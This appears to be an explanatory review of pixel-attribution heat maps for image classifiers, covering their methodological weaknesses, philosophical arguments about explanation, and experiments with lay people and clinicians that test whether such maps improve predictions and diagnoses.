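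Clark and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The images looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except in the networks trained without watermarks. They conclude that these methods respond strongly to the raw pixel values. For integrated gradients, at least, this follows partly from the definition. The zero baseline changed from a black image to a white one, so a whitish watermark differed less from it. The new attributions were correct for a comparison with white instead of black, but few people looking at the maps would realise that the comparison had changed.

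A second study varied the lightness of whole photographs of animals and vehicles. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal images and lightened half of the vehicle images. The AUROC of networks trained on this version fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on balanced images. Again, most methods gave lightness more importance in brighter test images, regardless of how the network had been trained. Deconvolution was an exception, because its maps reflected whether lightness had been informative.

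This result is limited because all the classifiers were small convolutional networks, all the methods ran with their default settings, and Clark and colleagues didn't control how much information the animals themselves provided. For the watermark, their use of absolute values is the most important limit. If a network uses the watermark as evidence for "dog", the watermark's contributions to that score should be mostly positive, while in a balanced network they might be positive in some images and negative in others. Taking absolute values removes this difference, so maps with signs might have distinguished the networks better. The result still applies directly to the many published heat maps that also leave out the signs.

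### Equally good networks with different maps

Suppose two pixels, one to the left of the other, are always equally bright in the training images. A network could use only the left pixel, only the right pixel or the average of the two, and it would give the same labels for those images. A faithful attribution would be different in each case, so the labels alone aren't enough to determine which attribution is correct.

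Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, looked for this in networks that predict how authentic an AI-generated picture will seem to people. They kept the weights of six existing image networks fixed and trained a small additional network on top of each to predict the ratings of 1,367 pictures. They repeated this ten times per network with different random starts and data splits, then compared maps from three methods, including Grad-CAM and masking image areas of several sizes.

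Several of the networks predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the best result possible given how inconsistent human ratings are. When the same type of network was trained repeatedly, its maps were mostly similar. Maps from different types generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings equally well. Two networks, both from the VGG family, mainly tracked the technical quality of the picture instead of its authenticity.

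The agreement within each type may be inflated, because the ten versions shared all their weights except those of the small network on top. The task was also to predict a rating rather than choose a label. Still, the weak agreement between types fits Carter and colleagues' earlier finding that the pixels that were enough for one ResNet-18 were often not enough for another.

Maps that differ between networks may all be accurate, since the networks may use different parts of the picture. The differences are a problem for someone who wants to learn about the pictures or the people who rated them, because a map may accurately show what one network uses and still be poor evidence about what makes a picture look authentic.

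Averaging attributions over many networks makes them more stable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) recommend this in *The Attribution Impossibility*, after finding that the ranking of inputs was unstable under retraining in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their evidence comes mostly from tabular data, not images. Interchangeable inputs are tied in the average. The average is a reasonable summary of what networks of this kind tend to use, but it may not describe the particular network whose label we want to explain.

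### Regions with a guarantee

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, try to limit how often an explanation leaves out something needed for the label. The user chooses the limit, for example 10% of the time. Their program takes an attribution map, keeps only the pixels that score above some threshold, and sets the rest to a baseline.

The program sets the threshold using a separate set of calibration images. For each image, it finds the highest threshold at which the remaining pixels still produce the original label. It then chooses a single threshold low enough for the required share of these images. With 99 images and a 10% error rate, about 90 must have a highest threshold at or above the chosen one. The same guarantee applies to new images if they come from the same source as the calibration images.

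The guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the attributions. If they are random, the program has to keep a very large region, possibly the whole image, so the size of the region is a useful measure of how good the attributions were. In tests on six image collections, a fast method for estimating Shapley values called FastSHAP gave the best results, and patches of similar pixels worked better than single pixels.

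This improves on a map with no error rate, but the guarantee is narrow. It applies only when the other pixels are replaced with one particular baseline, which again creates unnatural images. It also establishes only that the region's pixels are enough to produce the label, and the network may have relied on different pixels in the complete photograph. The theorem doesn't cover what the network learned, so a region that includes a watermark could be valid whether or not the watermark is a shortcut.

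### Training networks for steadier maps

Another response is to change the network. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a simple score H(w · x), in which a smooth function H transforms a weighted sum of the pixels. When the image changes from x to x′, the gradient map can change by at most

C ‖w‖² ‖x′ − x‖

where C is the largest curvature of H. A score that bends sharply can therefore have very different maps for two almost identical photographs, while a straighter one can't.

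Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small changes, so Bhusal and colleagues combined it with a step that blurs the feature maps early in the network. They measured how concentrated the maps were, and also how much they changed relative to changes in the network's output. These are the results for gradient maps, including those on ImageNette, a ten-class collection of larger photographs:

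| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, CIFAR-10 (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Instability, CIFAR-10 (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Instability, ImageNette (lower is better) | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated and more robust to noise added to the images, but less stable by the measure in the table. Blurring restored only part of the lost stability, and the ordinary network's maps were still the most stable. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on ImageNette by almost 30 percentage points.

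A score that follows a straighter line from the baseline to the image should help with the problem that Bilodeau and colleagues identified, since it has less room to reverse direction along the way. But the better maps explain only the new network, not why the old one labelled a photograph "baseball". Few people would replace a classifier that is right 96% of the time with one that is right 67% of the time to get a clearer explanation.

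It isn't always desirable for an explanation to stay the same across similar images either. Suppose a classifier accepts an image when one pixel's brightness is between 0.3 and 0.7 and rejects it otherwise. The smallest change that gets the image rejected is to darken the pixel if its brightness is 0.49, and to brighten it if its brightness is 0.51. An explanation based on the smallest change therefore has to reverse its sign between two images that look the same.

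## Why an accurate pixel answer is hard to act on

Attributions with none of these defects can still be hard to use. If the classifier is linear, occlusion, Shapley values and integrated gradients all agree, the contributions add up, and each one correctly predicts what happens when its pixel goes black. Even so, someone who receives the full list of contributions for the baseball photograph can't do much with it. Deep networks add further difficulties, even when the attributions are faithful.

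### An answer as long as the calculation

For a linear classifier with a black baseline, the complete list of pixel contributions is the whole calculation except the final addition. This is roughly what the critic in the baseball argument complained about.

This complaint is exaggerated for a deep network, because labeling a photograph typically takes billions of multiplications and a list of 50,176 numbers is tiny by comparison. The list leaves out every intermediate step, which keeps it short but also means it doesn't show how the network combined the pixels.

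A long answer is also easy to shorten if the contributions are complete, because their sums are then meaningful too. The table of sixteen squares, for example, can be reduced to two numbers, 8.1 points from the four squares in the middle and −0.6 from the other twelve. A heat map is also a summary, and a viewer can take it in at a glance.

But a square's total can hide positive and negative contributions that cancel out. Each of those squares has 3,136 pixels. If half of them contribute 0.001 points each and the other half −0.001, the total is zero, the same as for a square whose pixels don't affect the score. Yet blacking out only the positive half would lower the score by about 1.6 points.

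*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes any such grouping as a trade-off between keeping the size manageable and keeping information. The paper discusses the detectors inside a network, where the same problem arises because a person would need hours to go through all the detectors that each affect a label slightly. So explanations that don't use pixels can also be inconveniently long.

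### Pixels that depend on their neighbours

Olah and colleagues doubt that the pixel is the right unit of attribution. They argue that a pixel's meaning depends on other pixels and is lost under simple changes in brightness or contrast. They don't report an experiment on this, but a small calculation illustrates the argument.

Imagine a part of a network that detects edges. Its score is the difference in brightness between two neighbouring pixels, whichever is brighter:

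f = |x₁ − x₂|

Integrated gradients with a black baseline give these contributions:

| Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Score | Contribution of pixel 1 | Contribution of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | +1.0 |

Pixel 1 has a brightness of 0.2 in both of the top two rows, but its contribution changes sign because its neighbour is different. Both contributions are correct, but anyone who concluded from the first row that a brightness of 0.2 at this spot counts in favour of the label would be wrong about the second. This can't happen in a linear classifier, where a pixel's contribution doesn't depend on its neighbours.

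The bottom row shows the middle image with both pixels brightened by 0.1. The score hasn't changed, but the contribution of pixel 1 has grown by half because the baseline is still black. If we also brighten the baseline by 0.1, the contributions return to −0.2 and 0.9, so the sensitivity to brightness comes partly from the usual choice of baseline. The dependence on the neighbour is harder to remove, because the score depends on the two pixels together. "The two pixels differ by 0.7" is true of both the middle and the bottom row, and it is shorter than either pair of contributions.

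A small shift in the photograph changes the heat map less than it changes the individual pixels' contributions. If the whole photograph moves one column to the left, the pixel in row 96, column 110 shows what its right-hand neighbour showed before. In a network that treats all positions alike, its contribution changes from 0.0021 to 0.0018. At the edge of the stitching, the same shift could replace red thread with white leather and reverse the contribution's sign. The two lists of contributions would differ almost everywhere, but the heat maps would look practically identical because the pattern has moved by only 1/224 of the picture's width. Real networks don't treat all positions exactly alike, so an actual map may change more.

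### Where the evidence lies, but not what it is

A heat map that highlights the stitching on the baseball leaves open what it is about the stitching that matters. Here are invented scores for three networks whose maps all highlight it:

| What the network responds to | Original photograph | Stitching recoloured blue | Stitching straightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red thread of any shape | 9.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
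| Curved thread of any colour | 9.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| Only red, curved thread | 9.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Anyone who wants to know whether the network will recognise a ball with blue stitching has to find out which of the three it is, and the map does not show this. Olah and colleagues make a similar point about a photograph of a labrador, where they prefer to ask whether something like "floppy ear", detected at a certain position, affected the label, rather than whether the colour of a particular pixel did. Several detectors can respond at the same position, so a sharper map would not separate them.

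Even the full list, which has separate numbers for red, green and blue, may not show that redness mattered. A red pixel differs from a white one mainly in having little green and blue, and when the baseline is black, those low values get numbers close to zero.

The map does narrow down what to try. Recolouring and straightening the stitching still takes two extra runs of the classifier, but without the map somebody would first have to guess whether to edit the stitching, the leather or the grass.

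Sometimes a developer only needs to know which part of the image the score comes from. If most of the score for "baseball" comes from the grass, the developer can collect photographs of baseballs on other backgrounds and retrain the network without knowing whether it responds to the grass's colour or its texture.

### No counterpart in the next photograph

A bank that refuses two loans can compare how much income contributed to each refusal, because income means the same thing for both applicants. The pixel at row 96, column 110 may show stitching in one photograph, a glove in another and sky in a third, so its contributions can't be compared in the same way. Averaging the maps of a thousand baseball photographs would mostly show where the ball usually appears in the frame.

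People do learn from looking at several maps, but they do it by studying the photographs underneath. After ten maps, a viewer may decide that the network relies on the stitching, a general claim that could be tested on new photographs. But the viewer had to supply the word "stitching", because the attributions contain only positions and amounts.

The objection is much weaker for images that always have the same layout, such as passport photographs or pictures from a fixed camera above a conveyor belt. Pixels in the same position correspond at least roughly from one image to the next, so an average map can be informative. The objection is also weaker for a mark that always appears in the same place, like the red square in the corner of the sheep photographs.

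A larger unit also doesn't necessarily carry over from one image to another. Olah and colleagues sorted a network's internal responses to a photograph into a handful of groups, which made them much easier to survey, but they had to make a new set of groups for each image.

### Nothing to change or check

Someone turned away by a face-recognition gate can take off their glasses or stand closer to the light. Anything they do in front of the camera changes thousands of pixel values at once, so they cannot adjust a single pixel, such as the one in row 96, column 110, by itself.

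In a linear classifier, the weights are in principle enough to predict how removing a person's glasses would change the score. But somebody using them must also know how much each pixel value would change, and that requires a photograph of the person without glasses. They could get the new score by running the classifier on that photograph, so the weights save them no work.

Pixel explanations also give people little to check. A loan applicant may notice that the bank has recorded the wrong income, but a pixel value of 143 is much harder to dispute, because usually the only evidence of what it should have been is the photograph itself. The person at the gate doesn't need attributions to check that the photograph is in focus and shows the right face.

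In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. An Austrian court's expert thought she should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. The case concerned credit scoring, which uses data such as a date of birth and an address, so it doesn't settle what an image classifier's operator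 must provide. Still, a list of 50,176 pixel contributions closely resembles the kind of answer the court rejected. The alternative it suggested is also hard to use for images, because the smallest change that reverses an image's label is often too small for anyone to see.

### The square peg and the round hole

Several of these complaints relate to an old question in philosophy, whether deriving a fact is the same as explaining it. Putnam (1973), in *Reductionism and the nature of psychology*, uses the example of a rigid square peg slightly less than an inch across. It fits through an inch-wide square hole in a board but not through a round hole of the same width. Geometry explains why, since the peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner. In principle, one might also derive the result from a description of all the elementary particles in the peg and the board. Putnam denies that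 this derivation would be an explanation, because an explanation has to bring out the relevant features and not bury them in irrelevant information.

The list of pixel contributions resembles the particle derivation. It is true, and the label follows from it and the scores for the other labels, but the reader has to find what matters. Each photograph also needs a new list, just as each peg would need a new particle derivation, whereas the geometrical explanation covers both wooden and steel pegs.

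Lugg replies in *Putnam on reductionism* that one could insist that every such derivation is an explanation. Putnam's example would then show only that some explanations aren't revealing. This is a fair point about the word "explanation", and part of the 2015 argument about the baseball may have been only about that word, but the point doesn't help anyone who has to use the derivation.

Lugg's other objection is that the laws of particle physics alone don't determine what the peg does, because the derivation also needs a description of the peg as a particular arrangement of particles. Likewise, working out the pressure of a gas requires facts about its container as well as its molecules. A pixel list needs supplementing too, because it doesn't record that the pixels around row 96 show stitching. A person who adds that fact can sometimes make the list usable, so what the list leaves out may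 be at least as much of a problem as its length.

The philosophers Stephen Yablo and James Woodward have discussed a related requirement, that a cause should be proportionate to its effect. It should include the details that made a difference and leave out the rest. In Yablo's example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The pigeon would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so "because it was red" is a better answer than "because it was scarlet."

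The exact pixel values of the baseball photograph usually fail this requirement. If one red value had been 199 instead of 200, the label would almost certainly have been the same. But a pixel can meet the requirement. Su and colleagues changed the labels of some images by altering one pixel in each, and that pixel is a proportionate cause of the change.

The faint change to every pixel that fooled a linear classifier is a case in between. It didn't matter which half of the pixels somebody restored, so the proportionate cause is that more than half of them moved in the direction of their weights. This explanation is in terms of pixels and fits into one sentence.

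Many labels may have no short, proportionate cause. Networks have applied the label "baseball" to photographs of baseballs and to a red and white pattern that contains no ball. The images that get the label may have nothing simple in common. If so, the explanation "it shows a ball with red stitching" would be too narrow, and "it is one of the images that this network labels 'baseball'" would fit every case without explaining the label.

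### Why this label and not that one?

In 2019 Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and social scientists had found about everyday explanations. He concluded that people select a few of many causes, and that they usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Someone who asks why the network's label is "baseball" may want to know why it isn't "golf ball", and the causes worth selecting depend on that unstated alternative.

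Here are invented contributions for the photograph, added up over three areas:

| Area | To "baseball" | To "golf ball" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White leather and round outline | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| Stitching | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Grass | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

An ordinary heat map for "baseball" uses the first column of numbers and highlights the leather and outline most strongly. It correctly explains why the "baseball" score differs from the score of a black image, but someone choosing between the two kinds of ball needs to know why the label is "baseball" rather than "golf ball". The stitching is the whole reason for that, and the leather and outline slightly favour the golf ball. The last column, which makes this comparison, is no harder to calculate. With integrated gradients or Shapley values, a feature's contribution to the difference between two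 scores is its contribution to one score minus its contribution to the other.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies the questions people might bring to a heat map by whether they are about one label or a group of labels, and by whether they name an alternative. "Why a husky?" is about one label and "why a dog?" is about a group, and neither names an alternative. "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" and "why a car and not a truck?" each name one. The alternative can also be the rest of a group, as in "why a sports car and not some other kind of car?"

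Their husky example shows how easily a viewer can mix these up. A map that highlights the texture of the fur may be a good answer for someone comparing a husky with a shih-tzu, but it is irrelevant to why the network chose the label "dog" over "cat". Without a caption that states the question, the viewer can't tell which one the map answers. Olah and colleagues had already complained that the usual kind of map shows the evidence for only one label at a time.

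Elisha and colleagues get maps for the other questions by applying existing methods to a different function. To compare one label with another, they explain the difference between the two scores. For a group, they explain the sum of its scores. To compare one label with the rest of its group, they subtract the sum of all the other scores from that label's score, which can have odd results. Their group of cars has ten labels. Suppose a visible wheel raises each label's score by 1 point, so it doesn't help distinguish a sports car from the others. Under their formula, the wheel contributes 1 − 9 = −8 points and looks like strong evidence against a sports car. Subtracting the average of the other nine scores would correctly give 0.

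They tested the maps by blacking out the highest-ranked pixels, 10% at a time, and measuring how the probabilities of the competing labels changed. On the test for pairs of labels, with ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, integrated gradients, which works pixel by pixel, scored 13.5, and a version of the much coarser Grad-CAM scored 22.6, where higher is better. So a map can address the right question and still answer it fairly poorly. The tests didn't involve people, so they don't show whether viewers find such maps easier to use. Even the best of these maps would show only that the stitching matters, not whether its colour or its shape does.

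### When the short reason is false

These arguments are all for short reasons in familiar terms. But such a reason may be easy to act on because it describes how a person, rather than the network, would have chosen the label. Carter and colleagues found networks that could label an image from about 51 scattered pixels in which people could rarely recognise anything. If one of these networks labels a photograph "dog", then "because of the ears and the snout" would sound convincing, and a developer could easily check whether the ears and snout are visible. But the network might give the same label without them, in which case the developer would be testing the wrong thing. A list of faithful attributions would at least give the developer a chance to notice the mistake.

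A roughly correct word can still leave out an important difference. Olah and colleagues found that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has several detectors for floppy ears, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths, degrees of droop and surroundings. If the network makes mistakes only on dogs whose ears droop a little, the developer needs to know the degree of droop, but "floppy ear" describes all of these detectors. Olah and colleagues also point out that some familiar patterns have no ordinary name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

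## What people achieve when they are given pixel attributions

If these arguments are right, a heat map should help a developer notice that a network relies on the grass, but do little for a clinician deciding whether a diagnosis is correct. Researchers have tested this by giving heat maps to people such as crowd workers, radiographers and surgeons, and counting how often they got a task right.

Many researchers also asked people whether the maps helped. That is easier but less informative, because people may rate a map highly even when it hasn't improved their answers. People in these experiments often get the classifier's label along with the map. A label from an accurate classifier usually improves people's answers by itself, so researchers need to compare answers given with the label alone to answers given with both to measure what the map adds.

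### Predicting the classifier's answer

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict how it will label a new image, including when it will be wrong. Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 64 people. They showed everyone example photographs with a network's answers, showed some people heat maps as well, and asked whether the network would recognise a certain object in a new photograph. People who had seen heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, and the others 55.1%. People learned something from the maps about what the network responds to, but even with them they did only 10.7 percentage points better than the 50% expected from guessing.

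Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with 1,150 crowd workers. The workers studied photographs together with the classifier's labels and heat maps, then predicted its labels for new photographs without maps, which can give away the label. One comparison group never saw maps. Another saw maps from a program that marks eye-catching areas without using the classifier, to test whether any kind of highlighting improves people's predictions.

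There were three tasks, each with two possible labels. In the first, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, which was snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had mislabelled. The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over three sessions:

| Maps seen while learning | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
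|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times pixel value | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

Every method helped with the huskies and the leaves, but none helped noticeably with the ImageNet photographs. Grad-CAM produces the coarsest maps, but it was easily the best method for the huskies, where workers only had to notice that the map highlighted the snow. Knowing which part of the picture mattered may not have been enough for the ImageNet photographs.

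Colin and colleagues call SmoothGrad the most useful method overall, but in these averages Grad-CAM leads it by 8.5 points on the huskies and trails it by about 2 points on each of the other tasks, so their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. Small differences are also unreliable because each group had only about 30 people. On the ImageNet task, the score of the group whose maps did not depend on the classifier fell from 59.2% in the second session to 48.5% in the third.

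The standard faithfulness scores did not predict which maps would help. Colin and colleagues found that scores for how complicated a map looked and how hard it was to tell which feature it highlighted predicted this better. Their experiment tests faithfulness and clarity together, since a map that lacks either one leads to bad predictions.

### Checking whether a label is right

More often, people want to know whether to accept a label. In 2021 Giang Nguyen, Daeyoung Kim and Anh Nguyen studied this with 320 lay people and 11 experts. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs and photographs of dog breeds, some of them with adversarial changes. Overall, heat maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar photographs from the training set. On the dog breeds, people who used heat maps did worse than the classifier alone. Automatic scores of map quality were again a poor predictor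 of how well people did.

The result for dogs makes sense because a lay person who doesn't know what a Norwich terrier looks like can't judge the label "Norwich terrier" from a red patch on the ears, even if the patch shows exactly what the classifier used. Photographs of Norwich terriers would supply at least some of the missing knowledge.

### Finding a classifier's faults

Developers seem better placed, because they can investigate the classifier as well as accept or reject its labels. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), Shawn Im, Jacob Andreas and Yilun Zhou gave people two tasks from this kind of work, choosing between models and predicting how a model would respond to changed inputs. The researchers tried SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and an artificial "oracle" map designed to be simple and to point strongly to the answer.

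None of the maps, including the oracle, significantly improved performance on either task. People did describe the models more accurately when they had maps, so they had learned something, but it didn't help them choose or predict. The oracle result is the most interesting because an inaccurate attribution method can't explain it. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the maps had no effect.

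In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Stephen Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an image classifier. A trigger is a feature, such as a small patch, that makes the classifier give a particular wrong label. Because they had planted the triggers, they knew what a correct explanation should reveal. They tried 16 attribution methods on images that contained a trigger, but the methods often failed to identify it.

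In practice a developer wouldn't have those images. Casper and colleagues argue that any tool that examines a classifier on a set of images can reveal only the features that somebody was able to include in the set. A developer therefore can't rely on a map of an ordinary photograph to learn how the classifier will treat a photograph with an unfamiliar feature. The sheep with the missing red square were a mild example of this problem.

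Workers in the husky experiment did apply what they had learned to new photographs, but those photographs had the same kinds of background as the ones they had studied. A worker who knows that the snow matters can make a sensible guess about a husky on a ski slope, but cannot foresee the effect of a sticker on the dog's collar. If the classifier mislabels a photograph with such a sticker, a map may still help to find out why, but only afterwards.

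### What the clinical studies measured

Much of the recent evidence on how people use these maps comes from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images. Twenty-three of the studies appeared in 2025, and 37 used attribution methods, most often Grad-CAM.

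Most of the studies were small, with ten or fewer clinicians in 33 of them. The reviewers took sample size into account and rated the risk of bias as high in 31 studies, moderate in 13 and low in 8. These counts add up to 52, so at least one of them must be wrong. The largest group counted as clinicians, 118 people, came from an experiment whose participants weren't medical experts.

The reviewers also counted how often an explanation had a positive effect, using only studies that had measured the outcome directly:

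| Outcome | Studies | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 |
| Usefulness for clinical work | 22 | 20 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Avoiding reliance on wrong AI advice | 6 | 2 |

These counts include all types of explanation, not just heat maps. Results for the first three outcomes come mostly from ratings, which can be misleading even as a measure of understanding. In one of the better studies, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often thought they understood them better than they did. The reviewers classified another 21 of the 51 studies as recording only experts' opinions, without measuring whether an explanation changed a diagnosis.

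Many of the 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions came from studies that compared clinicians who had an AI with explanations to clinicians who had no AI. Ud Din and colleagues cite an experiment in which neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI that included heat maps. Almost all of that improvement came from the AI's labels.

### Neurosurgeons with and without the map

For that experiment, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues enrolled 35 neurosurgeons and trainees, 29 of whom finished (*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, 2024). They asked each participant to read 25 brain scans and say whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, and finally saw a SmoothGrad heat map and could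 change their answer again.

The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with both the answer and the map. The first increase was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the second wasn't (p = 0.35). Over 25 scans, the second increase of 0.8 percentage points means one more correct answer for every five surgeons.

The AI was right on 22 of these 25 scans (88%), so a surgeon could have matched it by copying every answer. The map could have helped most by exposing the AI's three mistakes. Jin and colleagues think it failed because it gave no explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that would help a doctor recognise a wrong answer. According to the review, 31% of the changes of mind that followed the maps were wrong.

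Jin and colleagues chose SmoothGrad because, of the 16 attribution methods they had compared, it best reflected the AI's decision process in their tests. Even so, they found its maps to be of little or no use.

The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how well each map agreed with their own judgement. In the four examples that Jin and colleagues print, the ratings would have been a poor guide to whether the AI was right. The average rating was 3.1 for one map of a correct answer and 6.7 for one map of an incorrect answer, although the researchers question the recorded diagnosis of the second scan.

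Comparing each surgeon's answers before and after seeing the map removes the effect of differences in skill between surgeons. But the surgeons always saw the map last, after answering twice, and people may be reluctant to change their minds a second time. An experiment that showed the map first could have a different result.

### Radiographers who saw the map first

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used this other order in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones whether X-rays of arms and hands showed anything abnormal. Participants first answered without help, then saw a heat map, and later saw the AI's answer.

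Accuracy was 52.2% without help, 52.8% after the map and 60.6% after the AI's answer. On examinations that showed an abnormality, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 58.5% after the map, a decline that Rainey and colleagues report as statistically significant. The students' overall accuracy fell by about four percentage points after the map, while the qualified radiographers' hardly changed. The students said that 23.5% of the maps had changed their minds, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers.

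The increase after people saw the AI's answer may not be due to that answer alone. People had judged one X-ray at a time before then, but they saw the AI's answer only after seeing all the X-rays in the examination. Some abnormalities are visible from only one angle, so the extra views could also have improved their answers. The comparison between no help and the map doesn't have this problem, though people got a second look at each image.

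The conditions were also unfavourable. Many participants used a mobile phone, and the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Rainey and colleagues had deliberately chosen a system that did well in the laboratory but badly on these clinical images. Average trust fell during the study by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5, among both students and radiographers. Losing trust in an AI this unreliable was reasonable, though a researcher who measured success by trust would have counted it as a failure.

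### A randomised comparison

In the preprint *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) had 31 medical geneticists diagnose genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Eighteen, chosen at random, saw only the AI's probabilities for each diagnosis. The other 13 also saw heat maps, along with scores for how much the eyes, nose and mouth had mattered.

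Everyone diagnosed the same 18 photographs before and after this help. Accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points in the group without maps and by 3.1 points in the group with them. This difference is small compared with the variation between people, so the experiment doesn't show that the maps did harm.

People were randomly assigned to the two groups, and both groups looked at every photograph twice. A second look therefore can't explain a difference between the groups, though it could explain a change in a simple before-and-after experiment. But 31 people may have been too few to reveal a moderate benefit from the maps.

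The review lists this study among those in which clinicians viewed heat maps favourably. However, Sümer and colleagues report that the geneticists liked the AI's predictions but were sceptical about the explanations.

### When the AI is wrong

A clinician who follows the AI blindly benefits when it is right and suffers when it is wrong. An explanation that helped people tell these cases apart would be very valuable, even if it did nothing else. Both of these experiments reported the cases separately. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with no help:

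| Help given | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographers and students: map only | 0.0 | −3.5 |
| Radiographers and students: map, then AI's answer | +13.4 | −4.8 |
| Geneticists: AI's answer only | +19.0 | −21.3 |
| Geneticists: AI's answer with map | +14.6 | −20.5 |

When the AI was wrong, the geneticists who saw maps lost about as much accuracy as those who didn't. Their confidence fell slightly more, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.06, so the maps may have made a few of them suspicious without leading them to the right diagnosis.

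Whether the AI helps on average depends heavily on how often it is wrong. Per photograph, the geneticists gained about as much when the AI was right as they lost when it was wrong, so an AI that was wrong half the time would have harmed them about as much as it helped. Sümer and colleagues chose photographs so that the AI got one in three wrong for each syndrome. In a clinic its mistakes might be rarer, which would increase the average benefit, but people might also be less alert to them.

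Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that had set out to measure reliance on wrong advice. Two reported an improvement, both using interfaces designed to reduce such reliance, for example by presenting arguments for and against a diagnosis. In another, ten clinicians followed the AI's advice 86% of the time, although the researchers had included cases it got wrong. In a further study, 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer became less accurate when the researchers added maps of the tumour's location to simpler AI advice.

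The largest experiment of this kind in the review involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms. Ud Din and colleagues left it out of their main count because the researchers designed the explanations by hand instead of generating them from an AI, but this also makes it a useful complement to the oracle experiment. Neither the heat maps alone nor the maps with added numerical information reduced the radiologists' reliance on wrong suggestions, so better attribution methods alone may not solve the problem.

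One possible reason is that a map for a wrong diagnosis still highlights something in the image. If it highlights a suspicious-looking spot, it may make the wrong diagnosis seem better supported. People may also not look closely enough. The review cites an eye-tracking experiment in which physicians paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

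The most favourable recent result comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) tested 76 dermatologists on photographs of melanomas and harmless moles. Their average accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with an explanation as well, a statistically significant gain of 2.8 percentage points (p = 0.013).

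Each dermatologist saw 16 images, so the gain is slightly less than half an image per person. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Among the 25 who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, the gain was 2.3 points and wasn't significant by itself.

Unlike the neurosurgeons' maps, these explanations named visual characteristics that dermatologists use to recognise melanomas and marked where the AI had found them. The result is therefore encouraging for explanations in medical terms, but it isn't evidence that pixel attributions help.

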